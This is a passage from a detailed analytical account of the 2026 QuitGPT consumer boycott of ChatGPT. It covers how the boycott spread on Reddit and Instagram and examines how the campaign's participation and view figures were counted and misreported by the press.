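Focusing on one company also made the boycott easier to join. Bregman argued that successful boycotts pick a single symbolic and vulnerable target, citing the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56. He later wrote in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* that great boycotts succeeded because ordinary people could take part "on a Tuesday afternoon". Galloway's site credited the QuitGPT team with the similar idea that the most effective boycotts were "narrow and easy".

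A commenter on the forum replied that Bregman had given only one example and no evidence that the Montgomery boycott was an important cause of the end of segregation. The criticism is fair, because Montgomery desegregated its buses after a federal court ruling in a separate lawsuit, which makes the boycott's own contribution hard to measure. The boycott was also difficult, as many people walked to work for a year. The practical case for a narrow boycott is stronger than the historical one, because a person is more likely to cancel one subscription than to work through Galloway's list of dozens.

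The harder objection was that QuitGPT sent people to companies with their own government and military work. Farrant noted that Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to develop AI prototypes for national security. OpenAI and Google had contracts of the same size. Another commenter on the forum pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the government use its AI for missile and cyber defense. In early February, a person who opposed all military use of AI had little reason to prefer Claude or Gemini to ChatGPT.

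Galloway was less selective, and his essay of 30 January named ChatGPT and Claude together as the first subscriptions to cancel. The surviving copy of his campaign's website doesn't list Claude, but it does list several Google services, including YouTube Premium and Google One. QuitGPT, by contrast, suggested switching to Google's chatbot.

By 17 February QuitGPT had expanded its answer about alternatives to argue that small companies and open-source models did far less to support authoritarianism than large companies did. This argument supports switching from ChatGPT to Confer, but not to Gemini, because Google is a much larger company than OpenAI. The organizers nevertheless kept both Gemini and Claude on their list.

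Asked whether Musk's AI company was "way worse", the organizers replied "Yes", and added that hardly anyone used Grok anyway. They therefore did not consider OpenAI the worst company. They chose ChatGPT because OpenAI's president had made a large, recent and easily explained donation, and because ChatGPT had enough customers for a boycott to hurt. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a target, and the objection about military contracts weakens them less than it would weaken a claim that Google and Anthropic were clean. But the strategy depends on other companies taking the boycott as a warning. The organizers later told psstpsst that they wanted to show "every other major company" that they could hold it accountable for similar practices.

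### What would end the boycott

The February demand was much narrower than the list of complaints. The organizers promised to stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending their donations to Trump, Republicans and the AI industry's super PAC. They didn't ask OpenAI to remove advertisements, change how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users or build fewer data centers. Nor did they ask it to keep its models away from ICE, even after they had put "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" above the demand. (The complaint about ICE was that it used OpenAI's technology, which isn't the same as funding it.)

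Because the demand was narrow, Brockman could have met most of it with one public statement, and OpenAI would not have had to give up any revenue. Reporters could have checked later filings to see whether he kept his word. Demands made after the Pentagon deal would have been harder to verify.

But individual executives had to make the commitment about their own money, which OpenAI could truthfully call a personal matter. The campaign also wanted an end to donations to any Republican, even one who opposed Trump or wanted to regulate AI. That made the campaign look more partisan than its concern about authoritarianism required, and gave OpenAI's leaders an easy reason to refuse.

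The demand also conflicted somewhat with the plan to push OpenAI "over the edge". A boycott meant to change a company's behavior has to give the company a way to end it, which isn't necessary if the goal is to bring the company down. The February text included both goals, and people could sign up for either.

### Reported attacks on the site

The organizers told psstpsst that three or four hacks had taken the site down, but they didn't say when the hacks happened or what the attackers did. Some or all of the hacks may have come after February. The mirror copies show that the site was working on 3 and 17 February.

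Sudden popularity can also bring down a small website, and without technical details we can't rule that out for at least some of the outages. Galloway's campaign had similar trouble. One commenter on his essay complained that the Resist and Unsubscribe site was often down. Another said antivirus software had flagged Galloway's site as dangerous, but thought a fault in the site was more likely than sabotage.

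An outage of the campaign's website would have stopped people from signing up and kept newcomers from reading the case for the boycott. People could still have cancelled their subscriptions, since they did that through OpenAI, Apple or Google, and the campaign's social media posts would have stayed up.

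## How the campaign spread on Reddit and Instagram (early February 2026)

QuitGPT seems to have spread on Reddit first. Many ChatGPT users there were already complaining about the chatbot, and the campaign gave them a political reason to leave and a website to visit. GameRevolution wrote in February that the campaign had been trending on Reddit "for quite some time" and had since caught on elsewhere. On Instagram, a post with the actor Mark Ruffalo brought the same message to a mass audience, including people who had probably never read a forum about AI.

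### Cancellation stories on Reddit

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each on its own subject. Members vote posts up or down and the popular ones rise, so someone with no followers can reach thousands of people who share an interest. ChatGPT subscribers who announced on r/ChatGPT that they were leaving could reach other users of the product.

MIT Technology Review reported on 10 February that Reddit users had posted a flood of stories about quitting ChatGPT in the previous few weeks. Many people complained about GPT-5.2, and others posted memes mocking ChatGPT's flattery. Some planned a "Mass Cancellation Party" in San Francisco, a joke about the mock funeral that an OpenAI employee had suggested for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the party took place.

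GPT-4o's admirers were angry about losing the model, which had nothing to do with Trump. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some were trying to recreate it themselves. People who cancel over GPT-4o want OpenAI to bring it back and might resubscribe if it did, while those who cancel over the Brockmans' donation want the company's leaders to spend their money differently.

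Reddit also had some of the people least likely to quit ChatGPT. On its website, QuitGPT mentioned a 37,000-member subreddit for people who were dating ChatGPT.

The campaign supplied a name and a link, so a person who cancelled because of GPT-5.2's writing could post under a shared label and send readers to quitgpt.org. This made the boycott look larger, but it also made motives harder to separate, since anyone could use the label whatever their reason for leaving. GameRevolution's article on why QuitGPT was trending covered the complaints about GPT-5.2, the mockery and the party as well as the donation, although it noted that these users had reasons other than politics.

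It is hard to say which motive was more common. Press accounts mostly summarized the Reddit posts without naming threads or giving vote counts, and no one seems to have sorted the posts by motive. MIT Technology Review's description suggests that complaints about the product were at least as common as political ones in early February.

The mix of complaints apparently changed later in the month. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Users Post Goodbye Messages as ChatGPT Cancellations Rise* described a noticeable increase in cancellation posts on r/ChatGPT through late February and early March. Some users objected to Sam Altman's political associations, and a growing number objected to OpenAI's military contracts. The article gave no figures for the increase, so this is only an impression of the subreddit.

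Reddit users also discussed how to cancel. One thread was titled "GPT Cancellation: Repeatedly Denied", according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Subscription Cancellation Flow Uses Repeated Pop-Ups to Block Users*. The original poster ran into a series of pop-ups while trying to cancel, and several commenters reported the same on other devices and browsers. Their screenshots showed discount offers, warnings and confirmation screens. "Denied" is probably too strong, because the screenshots showed extra steps before a cancellation rather than a refusal. But the thread gave people who were having trouble a place to ask for help.

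### One cancellation

The best-documented case is Alfred Stephen, the freelance software developer in Singapore who told OpenAI's exit survey "Don't support the fascist regime". MIT Technology Review reported that he was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and gushing replies, and had begun trying other chatbots, when he came across a Reddit post about QuitGPT and learned of Brockman's donation. "That's really the straw that broke the camel's back," he said, and he cancelled his subscription.

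Stephen's survey answer was purely political, and it would have been correct to count him as a boycotter. But if asked about ChatGPT a month earlier, he would have talked about its coding. He was already considering alternatives when the donation gave him a final reason to leave, and he might well have left eventually without it. QuitGPT at least brought the decision forward and changed what he told the company.

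Stephen's case also shows why Reddit suited the campaign. He was paying for ChatGPT, was dissatisfied with it, and knew of alternatives, so one post was enough to get him to cancel. He also lived in Singapore, far from the US organizers and their Signal chats. It is unclear whether he filled in the form on quitgpt.org. If he didn't, the campaign's sign-up figures don't include his cancellation.

But he is only one person, and a reporter chose him because he illustrated the story. His experience shows how a Reddit post could lead to a cancellation, but not how often that happened.

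### A smaller forum

The campaign spread to Lemmy, a network of small, independently run discussion sites that works much like Reddit. Around 12 February, Beep posted a link to quitgpt.org in Lemmy's Technology community under the headline of MIT Technology Review's article, so readers who clicked the headline went to the campaign's website instead of the article.

The post received about 1,190 votes and 148 comments. This was far less engagement than the campaign got on Instagram, but a lot for a community with about 10,000 active users a week.

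QuitGPT's organizers wanted to boycott one company, but some readers who replied wanted to widen the boycott. One asked, "Google ?" Another added Microsoft, Tesla, Twitter, Nvidia and Nestlé to the list, then suggested that people "forget buying altogether". The same reader later wrote about relying on open-source software run at home.

Lemmy attracts people who already distrust large technology companies, and many of them had probably never paid for ChatGPT. *QuitGPT*, a later post on a similar forum, says "I'm well aware that I'm preaching to the choir here". It followed the Pentagon deal and drew 13 comments. People on these forums could volunteer and share the link, but few had subscriptions to cancel.

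### The post with Mark Ruffalo

The campaign's best-known Instagram post, which the Guardian linked to in Bregman's article, dates from 8 February. Instagram encodes a post's creation time in the identifier in its web address, and this one decodes to about 7 p.m. UTC. *Mark Ruffalo vs. OpenAI* (Waghela, 2026), an entertainment blog post from 9 February, confirms the approximate date, saying that everyone was "buzzing" about Ruffalo's latest Instagram images.

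The Instagram post had several images and a caption, which GameRevolution quoted. The caption began "ChatGPT's president is Trump's biggest donor. It's time to boycott." It then appealed to "every artist who wants to fight back against AI and stand with Minneapolis" and ended by inviting people to join at quitgpt.org. Unlike on Reddit or Lemmy, web addresses in Instagram captions are normally not clickable, so people had to type the address or find the link on a profile.

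Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, attributed another line to Ruffalo, "their tech powers ICE". The same line appears just before the words "QUIT GPT" in Rude Vulture's *Mark Ruffalo Wants You To Boycott ChatGPT*, and may have been the text on one of the images. Rude Vulture also quoted campaign materials that urged artists to "perform skits, write songs, record TikToks, host parties" to cut through "AI slop".

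The caption was shorter and less accurate than the website's wording. Brockman is president of OpenAI, not of ChatGPT, and the caption left out the website's explanation of "Trump's biggest donor". The line about ICE was worse, because it suggested that the agency depends on OpenAI to find and arrest people, and not just to screen résumés. By the next day Waghela was listing "surveillance" among ICE's uses of GPT-4. Waghela may have got this elsewhere, but it is an easy conclusion to draw from the slogan.

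The appeal to artists to "fight back against AI" was also an awkward fit for a campaign that recommended other chatbots and whose organizers told psstpsst it was "not an anti-AI movement". They probably chose the phrase for actors, writers and illustrators who feared for their work. Ruffalo was a good person to deliver it because he had taken part in the 2023 actors' strike, according to Waghela, and had already protested against ICE by wearing a "Be Good" badge, apparently a reference to Renee Nicole Good.

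#### Was it a joint post?

A joint post appears on both accounts' profiles under both names, and Instagram can show it to either account's followers. The post has one set of likes, comments and views across both profiles.

The campaign and Ruffalo almost certainly published the post jointly, though only GameRevolution described it that way, writing that the campaign's page had acted "in conjunction with" him. Others wrote that he had shared or amplified the campaign's materials, which could mean that he reposted them separately. But MIT Technology Review credited the campaign with a post that had more than 36 million views, and eight days later two South Korean newspapers credited Ruffalo with one that had more than 40 million. Two separate posts with the same message are unlikely to have done so well in the same few days.

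The joint post helped the organizers a great deal because their account was new and Ruffalo had millions of followers. A mention in his Instagram story would have disappeared after 24 hours, but the joint post kept the images and his followers' likes on the campaign's own page. Ruffalo's and QuitGPT's figures for the post are the same, so adding them together would double-count them.

#### Ruffalo's comment on alternatives

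Ruffalo also suggested replacements for ChatGPT, apparently in a comment under the post. He wrote that other chat apps were "just as good, or cheaper or more private", and named Proton's Lumo and DuckDuckGo, a search company that offers private access to chatbots. The comment received more than 40,000 likes, according to Rude Vulture.

The Instagram post also started arguments. By 12 February, people were discussing it on r/Fauxmoi, a subreddit about celebrities rather than AI. The Express Tribune's *Mark Ruffalo backs QuitGPT movement urging boycott of ChatGPT* (2026) included a thread from the subreddit whose title mentioned "a lot of debates" in the replies to Ruffalo. The newspaper described the reaction as mixed, with some fans praising him for taking a stand and others doubtful about mixing entertainment with political criticism of technology.

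Ruffalo may have influenced the campaign's advice, since QuitGPT's organizers added Lumo to their recommended chatbots between 3 and 17 February. But in the same period they also added Alpine, which Ruffalo isn't known to have mentioned, so they may just have been expanding the list. They did not add DuckDuckGo.

### The Instagram figures

Reports of the campaign's Instagram numbers cover different posts and different dates.

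| When reported | What the figure covers | Views | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Post from the campaign | More than 36 million | 1.3 million |
| Probably between 10 and 18 February | Post with Ruffalo | Not given | 1.5 million |
| 18 February | Ruffalo's post | More than 40 million | More than 2 million |
| 22 April | All the campaign's social media posts over five weeks | More than 200 million | Not given |
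| Spring, after the Pentagon deal | The campaign's first Instagram post | 20 million | Not given |

The top three rows are consistent with one post gaining likes and comments over ten days. GameRevolution reported 1.5 million likes and 7,400 comments without giving a date, but it cited MIT Technology Review's article of 10 February, and its count is lower than the 2 million likes in Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI executives make large donations to Trump-supporting SuperPACs* gives the same two totals as Financial News in nearly the same words, so the two newspapers probably shared a source and do not confirm each other.

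The post reached about 36 million views in roughly two days, and the Korean reports suggest it gained only a few million more in the following week.

The figure of "more than 40 million" views was probably old or very conservative, because it doesn't quite fit the number of likes. On 10 February the post had about one like for every 28 views. If it then gained only 4 million views and 700,000 likes, there was about one like for every six later views, which is hard to believe. At the earlier rate, 2 million likes would mean about 55 million views, so the post may have had many more than 40 million by 18 February.

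The organizers' figure of 20 million for their first post is harder to match to a specific post. If they meant the Ruffalo post, the figure is about half its total, and they may have been remembering the number that first shocked them. Campaigners don't usually understate their success, so the simpler explanation is that they meant an earlier post. A post that popular would also help explain how a new campaign got Ruffalo's attention, but the early coverage doesn't mention one.

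A spokesperson told The New Arab that the campaign's posts, possibly on several platforms, had received 200 million views in five weeks. This total is consistent with the other figures, but they aren't enough to confirm it. The Ruffalo post would account for a fifth of the total if it had 40 million views, and more than a quarter if it had 55 million. The spokesperson did not say when the five weeks began, but the campaign started in late January, so the period must have included the Pentagon deal at the end of February. The total therefore doesn't show how far QuitGPT had spread in early February.

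### What a view measures

Instagram made views its main measure for all kinds of posts in 2024. It counts a view each time a video starts to play or replay. For still images, it counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, according to Martechvibe's *Instagram to Use Views as New Primary Metric*. When Instagram introduced the change, its head, Adam Mosseri, explained that one person can view the same post several times, The Verge reported.

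Instagram has a separate measure called reach, which is an estimate of how many unique users have seen a post at least once, according to *Instagram Media Insights*, parent company Meta's guide for software developers. Account holders can look up the reach of their own posts. In interviews, QuitGPT's organizers quoted views, as most campaigns would, since views are always at least as high as reach.

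Reach counts each person once, so someone who saw Ruffalo's post three times added three views but only one to its reach. If everyone had seen it three times, 36 million views would have come from 12 million people.

An account can like a post only once, so 1.3 million likes means that at least 1.3 million accounts had seen it by 10 February. The total was therefore between 1.3 million and 36 million accounts, and probably slightly fewer people, because some people have more than one account.

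View counts are also a weak measure of attention. Meta counts a view of a short video even if the person skips it within three seconds, though it calculates the share of such views separately. A still image counts as viewed once it appears on the screen. Meta's tools don't give separate figures for each image in a set, so even the organizers may not know how many people swiped past the first image to read the rest.

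The figure of 36 million views has some smaller uncertainties. Meta's basic count excludes views from advertising, but another count includes them, along with views on Facebook. The organizers haven't specified which count they used, though there is no sign that they paid to promote the post. The data can also be up to 48 hours late, and the post was only two days old when the figure came out.

Even a few million people would be a very large audience for a campaign that was about two weeks old. But seeing the post was much easier than acting on it. As Tom's Guide put it, "loud doesn't always equal large". The organizers reported 17,000 sign-ups at the time, or about one for every 2,100 views.

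### How Instagram changed the campaign

The organizers had not planned to build the campaign around social media. They told psstpsst that they put much of their early effort there because of the response to their first post.

Between 3 and 17 February, the organizers also changed the label on the website's counter from people who "have joined the boycott" to people who "have taken action". Under the new label, sharing a post counted as taking part.

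The posts also covered topics other than Brockman. According to The New Arab, one that went viral in February drew on a report by the German broadcaster DW about workers in Kenya who spend hours looking at explicit and abusive material, or holding disturbing conversations, to train AI models. This issue is unrelated to Trump or ICE, and it applies to other AI companies too. It probably appealed to people outside the US who had little interest in an American super PAC.

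The organizers also used humor. "We literally put memes on our page," they said, explaining that they did not want to be somber. This brought their tone closer to that of Reddit, where people had been making fun of ChatGPT before the campaign began.

By mid-February, other users were producing much of the campaign's material. Financial News reported that people were posting screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions on X, Instagram and Bluesky under the QuitGPT hashtag. A screenshot is better evidence than a ticked box on the website because it normally shows that someone had a paid subscription and ended it. It also shows the person's friends that leaving is possible, which matters if the organizers were right that many users didn't know about alternatives. But nobody has counted the screenshots, and people can resubscribe after posting them.

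### Katy Perry and other supporters

The singer Katy Perry's support is much less certain than Ruffalo's. Bregman wrote in The Guardian on 4 March that both had "thrown their weight behind" QuitGPT. He linked to the Instagram post for Ruffalo, but his link for Perry went to a Facebook post in which the technology news site Cybernews reported that she had announced she was subscribing to Claude.

QuitGPT suggested subscribing to Claude, among other things, and Cybernews connected Perry's announcement with the calls to leave ChatGPT. But a person can pay for Claude without cancelling ChatGPT or objecting to Brockman's donation, and there is no evidence that Perry mentioned QuitGPT or sent anyone to its website. The organizers didn't name her when they listed their supporters for psstpsst, although she is more famous than anyone they did name. It is safer to call her a celebrity who publicly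 chose a competitor during the boycott.

There is also no sign that Perry contributed to the growth in early February. The two Korean newspaper reports of 18 February don't include her among the campaign's well-known supporters. They list Ruffalo, Galloway, Bregman and Thornton, an actor and digital producer whose first name the newspapers spell differently. Of these four, only Ruffalo is known to have brought the campaign tens of millions of views.

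## How many people took part, and what the figures counted

Nobody knows how many people cancelled ChatGPT because of QuitGPT. The organizers published totals that rose from 17,000 in early February to more than four million in the spring, but they changed what they were counting. Many journalists reported the totals as cancellations.

| Date (2026) | Published total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
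| 10 February | More than 17,000 | Sign-ups on the website |
| 13 February | More than 700,000 | Probably sign-ups and social media shares together |
| Late February | 1.2 million | Sign-ups and shares |
| About 2 March | 1.5 million | Actions, including cancelling, sharing and signing up |
| By 6 March | 2.5 million | An estimate from sign-ups, shares and app-usage data |
| Spring | 4.5 million | People who had "formally joined" through social media and the petition |
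| 10 June | 4 million | An estimate from sign-ups, shares and app-usage data |

MIT Technology Review reported the first figure, and the organizers gave the 4.5 million figure in an interview with psstpsst. That is higher than the website's figure in June, perhaps because the organizers rounded down for the site or spoke imprecisely in the interview.

### From 17,000 to 700,000 in three days

MIT Technology Review reported 17,000 sign-ups on 10 February, and Futurism reported 700,000 supporters three days later. If both figures counted form entries, about 683,000 people filled in the form in those three days, an average of more than two every second, which is hard to believe. As of 10 February, there had been about one sign-up for every 2,100 views of the Instagram post with Mark Ruffalo. At that rate, another 683,000 sign-ups would have required more than 1.4 billion additional views.

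More likely, the organizers had started counting something else. Between 3 and 17 February, they changed the counter's label from people who had joined to people who had taken action, and added a footnote that defined taking action as "Shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org".

Shares could easily fill the gap, since the Ruffalo post had 1.3 million likes by 10 February. An early article in Tom's Guide also gave two figures side by side: tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit their subscriptions, and 700,000 had "committed to the boycott". If both were current, fewer than one in seven actions was a sign-up. (Tom's Guide may just have been rounding up the older 17,000, though.)

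Share counts, like view counts, don't show how many people took part. Someone who sends a post to five friends may add five shares, then one more action by filling in the form. Sharing the post to mock it would count too. The organizers haven't said whether they corrected for any of this.

The organizers later added app usage data as a third source for their count. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* quotes the site's explanation that the 2.5 million was estimated from signatures on the site, the number of social media shares and "credible app usage data". The organizers had made this change by 6 March, when The Daily Ittefaq's *Over 2.5 million users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* (2026) listed the same three sources. They did not name the firm that supplied the app data or explain how they had turned it into a number of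 people.

If the total includes estimated uninstalls, which rose steeply after the Pentagon deal, it counts people who removed the app without having heard of QuitGPT. It could also count a supporter three times if that person shared a post, signed up and deleted the app.

The campaign's Instagram following grew much more slowly than the counter. The account's operator told Axios that it had gained about 10,000 followers after the Pentagon news (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). The counter rose by about 300,000 between late February and 2 March. People can share a post without following the account, so the figures are compatible, but they suggest that most of the new actions involved little contact with the campaign.

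The effective altruism forum commenter who noticed that only one box on the form meant a cancelled subscription also read the footnote, and took the 1.2 million to include everyone who had ticked any box. The commenter was "more curious" about how many had cancelled or committed to not paying in future. The organizers could presumably get that number from the form responses, but they don't appear to have published it. Even unverified, it would be more informative than any of the totals in the table.

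### How actions became cancellations

Some outlets described the counter correctly. Farrant wrote on 2 March that the 1.5 million had cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a similar definition of the 2.5 million. Many other outlets treated the counter as the number of people who had left ChatGPT.

Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* begins by saying that 700,000 users had "pledged to cancel" ChatGPT Plus, which was too strong because sharing a post was enough to be counted. But its last paragraph calls them "700,000 cancellations". The article does warn that the numbers came from the organizers and that nobody had independently verified them. TechRadar had made the same mistake with the first 17,000 sign-ups, describing them as people who had cancelled or would cancel.

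On 3 March, a day after Farrant's article, The Week's *Why users are mass cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions* (2026) said the website claimed that 1.5 million users had cancelled. In *ChatGPT Loses 1.5 Million Users Amid Pentagon Deal*, Chakraborty read the counter as the number of users who had already left.

StrongYes then reported, citing the Times of India, that more than 1.5 million users had left within 48 hours of the Pentagon announcement. It also mentioned Forbes, which had cited a "boycott-tracking website", presumably quitgpt.org. All three probably relied on the same counter. The 48-hour period cannot be right. The counter seems to have reached 1.2 million before the deal, because another comment in the same forum thread referred to Anthropic's decision, due "by Friday", 27 February, as still to come. That leaves about 300,000 actions for the days after the deal.

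Two writers made a subtler mistake, treating an old total as the number of cancellations within a newer one. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* divides the 2.5 million into people who took some action and 1.5 million who cancelled paid subscriptions. The columnist really had cancelled, and claimed a place among the 1.5 million. Shankaran, the founder of a software company, listed 1.5 million people who took action and 700,000 cancellations. (The same table moved the 36 million Instagram views to X.)

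The campaign's sympathizers were no more careful with the figures. In The Guardian, Bregman described QuitGPT as asking people to cancel their subscriptions and then wrote that more than a million had "answered the call". psstpsst introduced its interview with the organizers by saying the campaign had mobilized over four million people to cancel, but in the interview the organizers claimed only 200,000 cancellations.

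*Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, contains the claim, in an AI-generated summary, that QuitGPT "mobilized over 1.5 million people". The number was the campaign's own estimate, which that sentence omits, and its place in an official-looking database makes it seem more reliable than it was.

The claim that 700,000 people had cancelled by the middle of February is doubtful because so few people pay for AI. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School working paper that used card data on 174 million consumers. In April 2026, about 2.9 percent of US consumers paid for at least one major AI service. If the Ruffalo post's first 36 million views came from 36 million different people who paid for AI at this rate, about a million of them would have had a subscription, some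 of them to Claude or Gemini. For 700,000 to have cancelled, nearly every ChatGPT subscriber among them would have had to do so within a few days. Ruffalo's audience may have been more likely than average to pay, but it was smaller than 36 million.

### The totals against the size of ChatGPT

The campaign's figures can be compared with OpenAI's size at the time. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition between AI companies, reports that around the end of February OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, 50 million paying subscribers and annualized revenue of $25 billion.

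| Campaign figure | Share of weekly users | Share of subscribers, if all had paid and left |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 sign-ups | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| 700,000 actions | 0.08% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 million actions | 0.28% | 5% |
| 4 million actions | 0.44% | 8% |
| 200,000 estimated cancellations | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The last column is deliberately unrealistic for the first four rows, since many of the people they count had only shared a post or had never paid. The boycott's effect could still be larger than the table shows, because people could quit over Brockman's donation without telling the campaign.

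The comparison with Instagram views is even looser. One person can account for several views, and some people who signed up came from Reddit or news articles, so the comparison doesn't show how many viewers the post persuaded.

In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagines 10 million users leaving, four times the campaign's count in early March. If 5 percent of them were paying subscribers, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month. The yearly loss, which Alberto called "a rounding error", would be $120 million, or 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion that OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026.

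This depends heavily on the assumption that 5 percent pay. Boycotters might be more likely to pay than other users, because the campaign was aimed at subscribers. If a quarter of the 10 million paid, the loss would be $600 million, or 2 percent of revenue, which investors might well notice. But the campaign fell far short of 10 million departures, even if every action had been a departure.

### The estimate of 200,000 cancellations

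The organizers estimated in the psstpsst interview that they had "directly caused" more than 200,000 cancellations, and that these had reduced OpenAI's market capitalization by $1.5 billion. They did not explain how they reached either number, and psstpsst said it had not verified them.

The organizers may have reached 200,000 by counting the people who ticked the cancellation box, which would make it a total of unchecked claims by actual subscribers. They may instead have estimated it from the four million actions on the counter. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it in 2025, and 5 percent of four million is exactly 200,000. That estimate would assume that the people behind the four million actions were as likely to pay as other users and that every one who paid then cancelled, so it would provide no new evidence about cancellations. The match could be a coincidence, and the organizers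 could settle the question by publishing their calculation.

The $1.5 billion is easier to reconstruct. The organizers were collaborating with Galloway and probably used his method with more recent numbers. He had multiplied the $240 a year that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays by 42 to get $10,000, and Moneywise reported his formula with a multiple of 40. The organizers' total works out at $7,500 for each cancellation, or about 31 times $240. Dividing a valuation of $850 billion by the newer revenue figure of $25 billion gives a multiple of 34.

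Market capitalization is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares, but OpenAI's shares had no daily market price. Investors value a private company when they negotiate a funding round or buy shares from employees and early backers. To show a loss of $1.5 billion, the organizers would need a lower price in one of these deals and a reason to attribute it to the boycott. That loss would be less than 0.2 percent of an $850 billion valuation, too small to detect in a negotiated price that depends mostly on guesses about the 2030s.

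The lost revenue is a more reliable figure. If 200,000 people cancelled Plus and did not resubscribe for a year, OpenAI lost $48 million, about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

### Users OpenAI was already losing

"Directly caused" is the hardest part of the organizers' claim to defend, because AI companies lose subscribers all the time. The Harvard paper found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept between 20 and 45 percent of their subscribers over a year, according to Lisa. Alberto puts OpenAI's individual subscribers at 35 million. Even at 45 percent retention, about 19 million would leave in a year, or 53,000 a day. At that rate, 200,000 cancellations would equal about four days of ordinary departures. This is a rough calculation, because the paper covers only US consumers, but it shows how easily a boycott of that size could go unnoticed amid normal turnover.

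The paper also found that switching rises sharply around major model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, the same month that QuitGPT took off, so some people who moved to Claude then were probably just trying a better product.

ChatGPT's falling market share is weak evidence for the boycott. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reported estimates from the app-analytics firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026. Over the same year, Gemini's share rose from about 15 to 25 percent and Grok's from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. The boycott's organizers had barely started by then, so they could not have caused ChatGPT's fall. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, connected Gemini's rise to its new Gemini 3 model and a popular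 image generator, and noted that Altman had declared a "code red" in December over the competition.

ChatGPT was still growing, though. Blacker (2026) reported in *Gen AI Chatbots*, Apptopia's data brief for February, that the whole chatbot app market grew 152 percent over the year. If that refers to daily users, ChatGPT's 45.3 percent share of the larger market was about 65 percent more people than its 69.1 percent share of the smaller one. Monthly visits to ChatGPT's website rose by half, from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion, according to Kantrowitz. About a fifth of chatbot users had at least two of the apps, so a new Claude or Gemini user had not necessarily left ChatGPT.

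Even the 45.3 percent figure is uncertain. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the January edition of the same brief, put ChatGPT's share of daily US users at only about 35 percent. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have gained ten points in a few weeks while its rivals were growing fast, so Apptopia probably changed its method or the set of apps it compared. A ten-point difference between the two briefs would hide any effect QuitGPT had in February.

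Later figures are also hard to attribute to QuitGPT alone. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* reported that Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites rose from 0.92 percent in January to 2.91 percent in March, and that many people credited QuitGPT. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had put Claude in the news, and some of its new users may never have seen a QuitGPT post.

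### Does a boycott need a critical mass?

Dana Fisher, a sociologist who studies protest, told MIT Technology Review that waves of cancellations rarely change what a company does unless they reach a critical mass. Judging by the organizers' own figures, QuitGPT was probably well short of critical mass, though that depends on where the threshold lies.

Alberto borrowed a threshold from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. The researchers had ten groups of 20 people agree on a convention, then added participants who were secretly instructed to push for a different one. Each group kept its convention until the dissenters made up 25 percent of the group, and then everyone switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people. But people in the experiment did better by matching one another, whereas someone who uses Claude loses little if their friends use ChatGPT.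 Alberto admits that the threshold for abandoning a product may be lower.

In his January essay, Galloway wrote that a 2 percent fall in revenue would matter to OpenAI but not to the cosmetics company L'Oréal, because investors had priced in almost perfect growth for OpenAI. Two percent of $25 billion is $500 million, or about 2.1 million Plus subscriptions for a year. That is a much more realistic target than 225 million people, but the organizers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is only about a tenth of it.

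The better argument for QuitGPT is that publicity can matter without a critical mass of participants. The organizers wanted other chief executives to "think twice" before supporting Trump, and headlines about a boycott can deter an executive who hasn't seen OpenAI's accounts. They also told psstpsst that AI companies depend on their workers, who have "immense power to change policy from within". A few hundred researchers embarrassed by their employer could worry OpenAI more than 200,000 lost subscriptions, because researchers are much harder to replace.

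MediaPost's columnist, who had cancelled and supported the cause, expected to cause a little pain and add to "a PR problem", and compared cancelling to "writing a cranky letter to the CEO". The inflated totals probably helped with this kind of pressure, since "1.5 million" makes a better headline than "17,000". But they also gave OpenAI an easy reply if anyone asked how many of those people had ever been customers.

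## How the press picked up the story, in the US and abroad (from 10 February 2026)

American news outlets covered the wider subscription boycott before they covered QuitGPT. Gizmodo's *Anti-ICE Protesters Have Started a Month-Long Tech and AI Boycott* described Galloway's Resist and Unsubscribe as a strike against ten technology companies. On 7 February, NPR's Juliana Kim (2026), in *DVDs and public transit*, described people who were already boycotting big tech. One woman in Portland, Oregon, was buying DVDs instead of paying for Netflix and Apple TV, and another was taking public transit instead of Uber. A ChatGPT boycott therefore fit a kind of story that editors already knew.

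Three days later, MIT Technology Review published the first known article about QuitGPT in a major publication, written by Michelle Kim. Much of the coverage over the next ten days drew on that article, and most of the rest drew on the campaign's website and social media.

### What MIT Technology Review reported

The magazine presented QuitGPT as a political protest. Its subheading, which Beep copied to Lemmy with the headline, described a backlash against ICE and a broader movement against AI companies' ties to Trump. But the article opened with Alfred Stephen, the developer in Singapore, who was unhappy with ChatGPT before he heard of the donation. This opening later caused some confusion.

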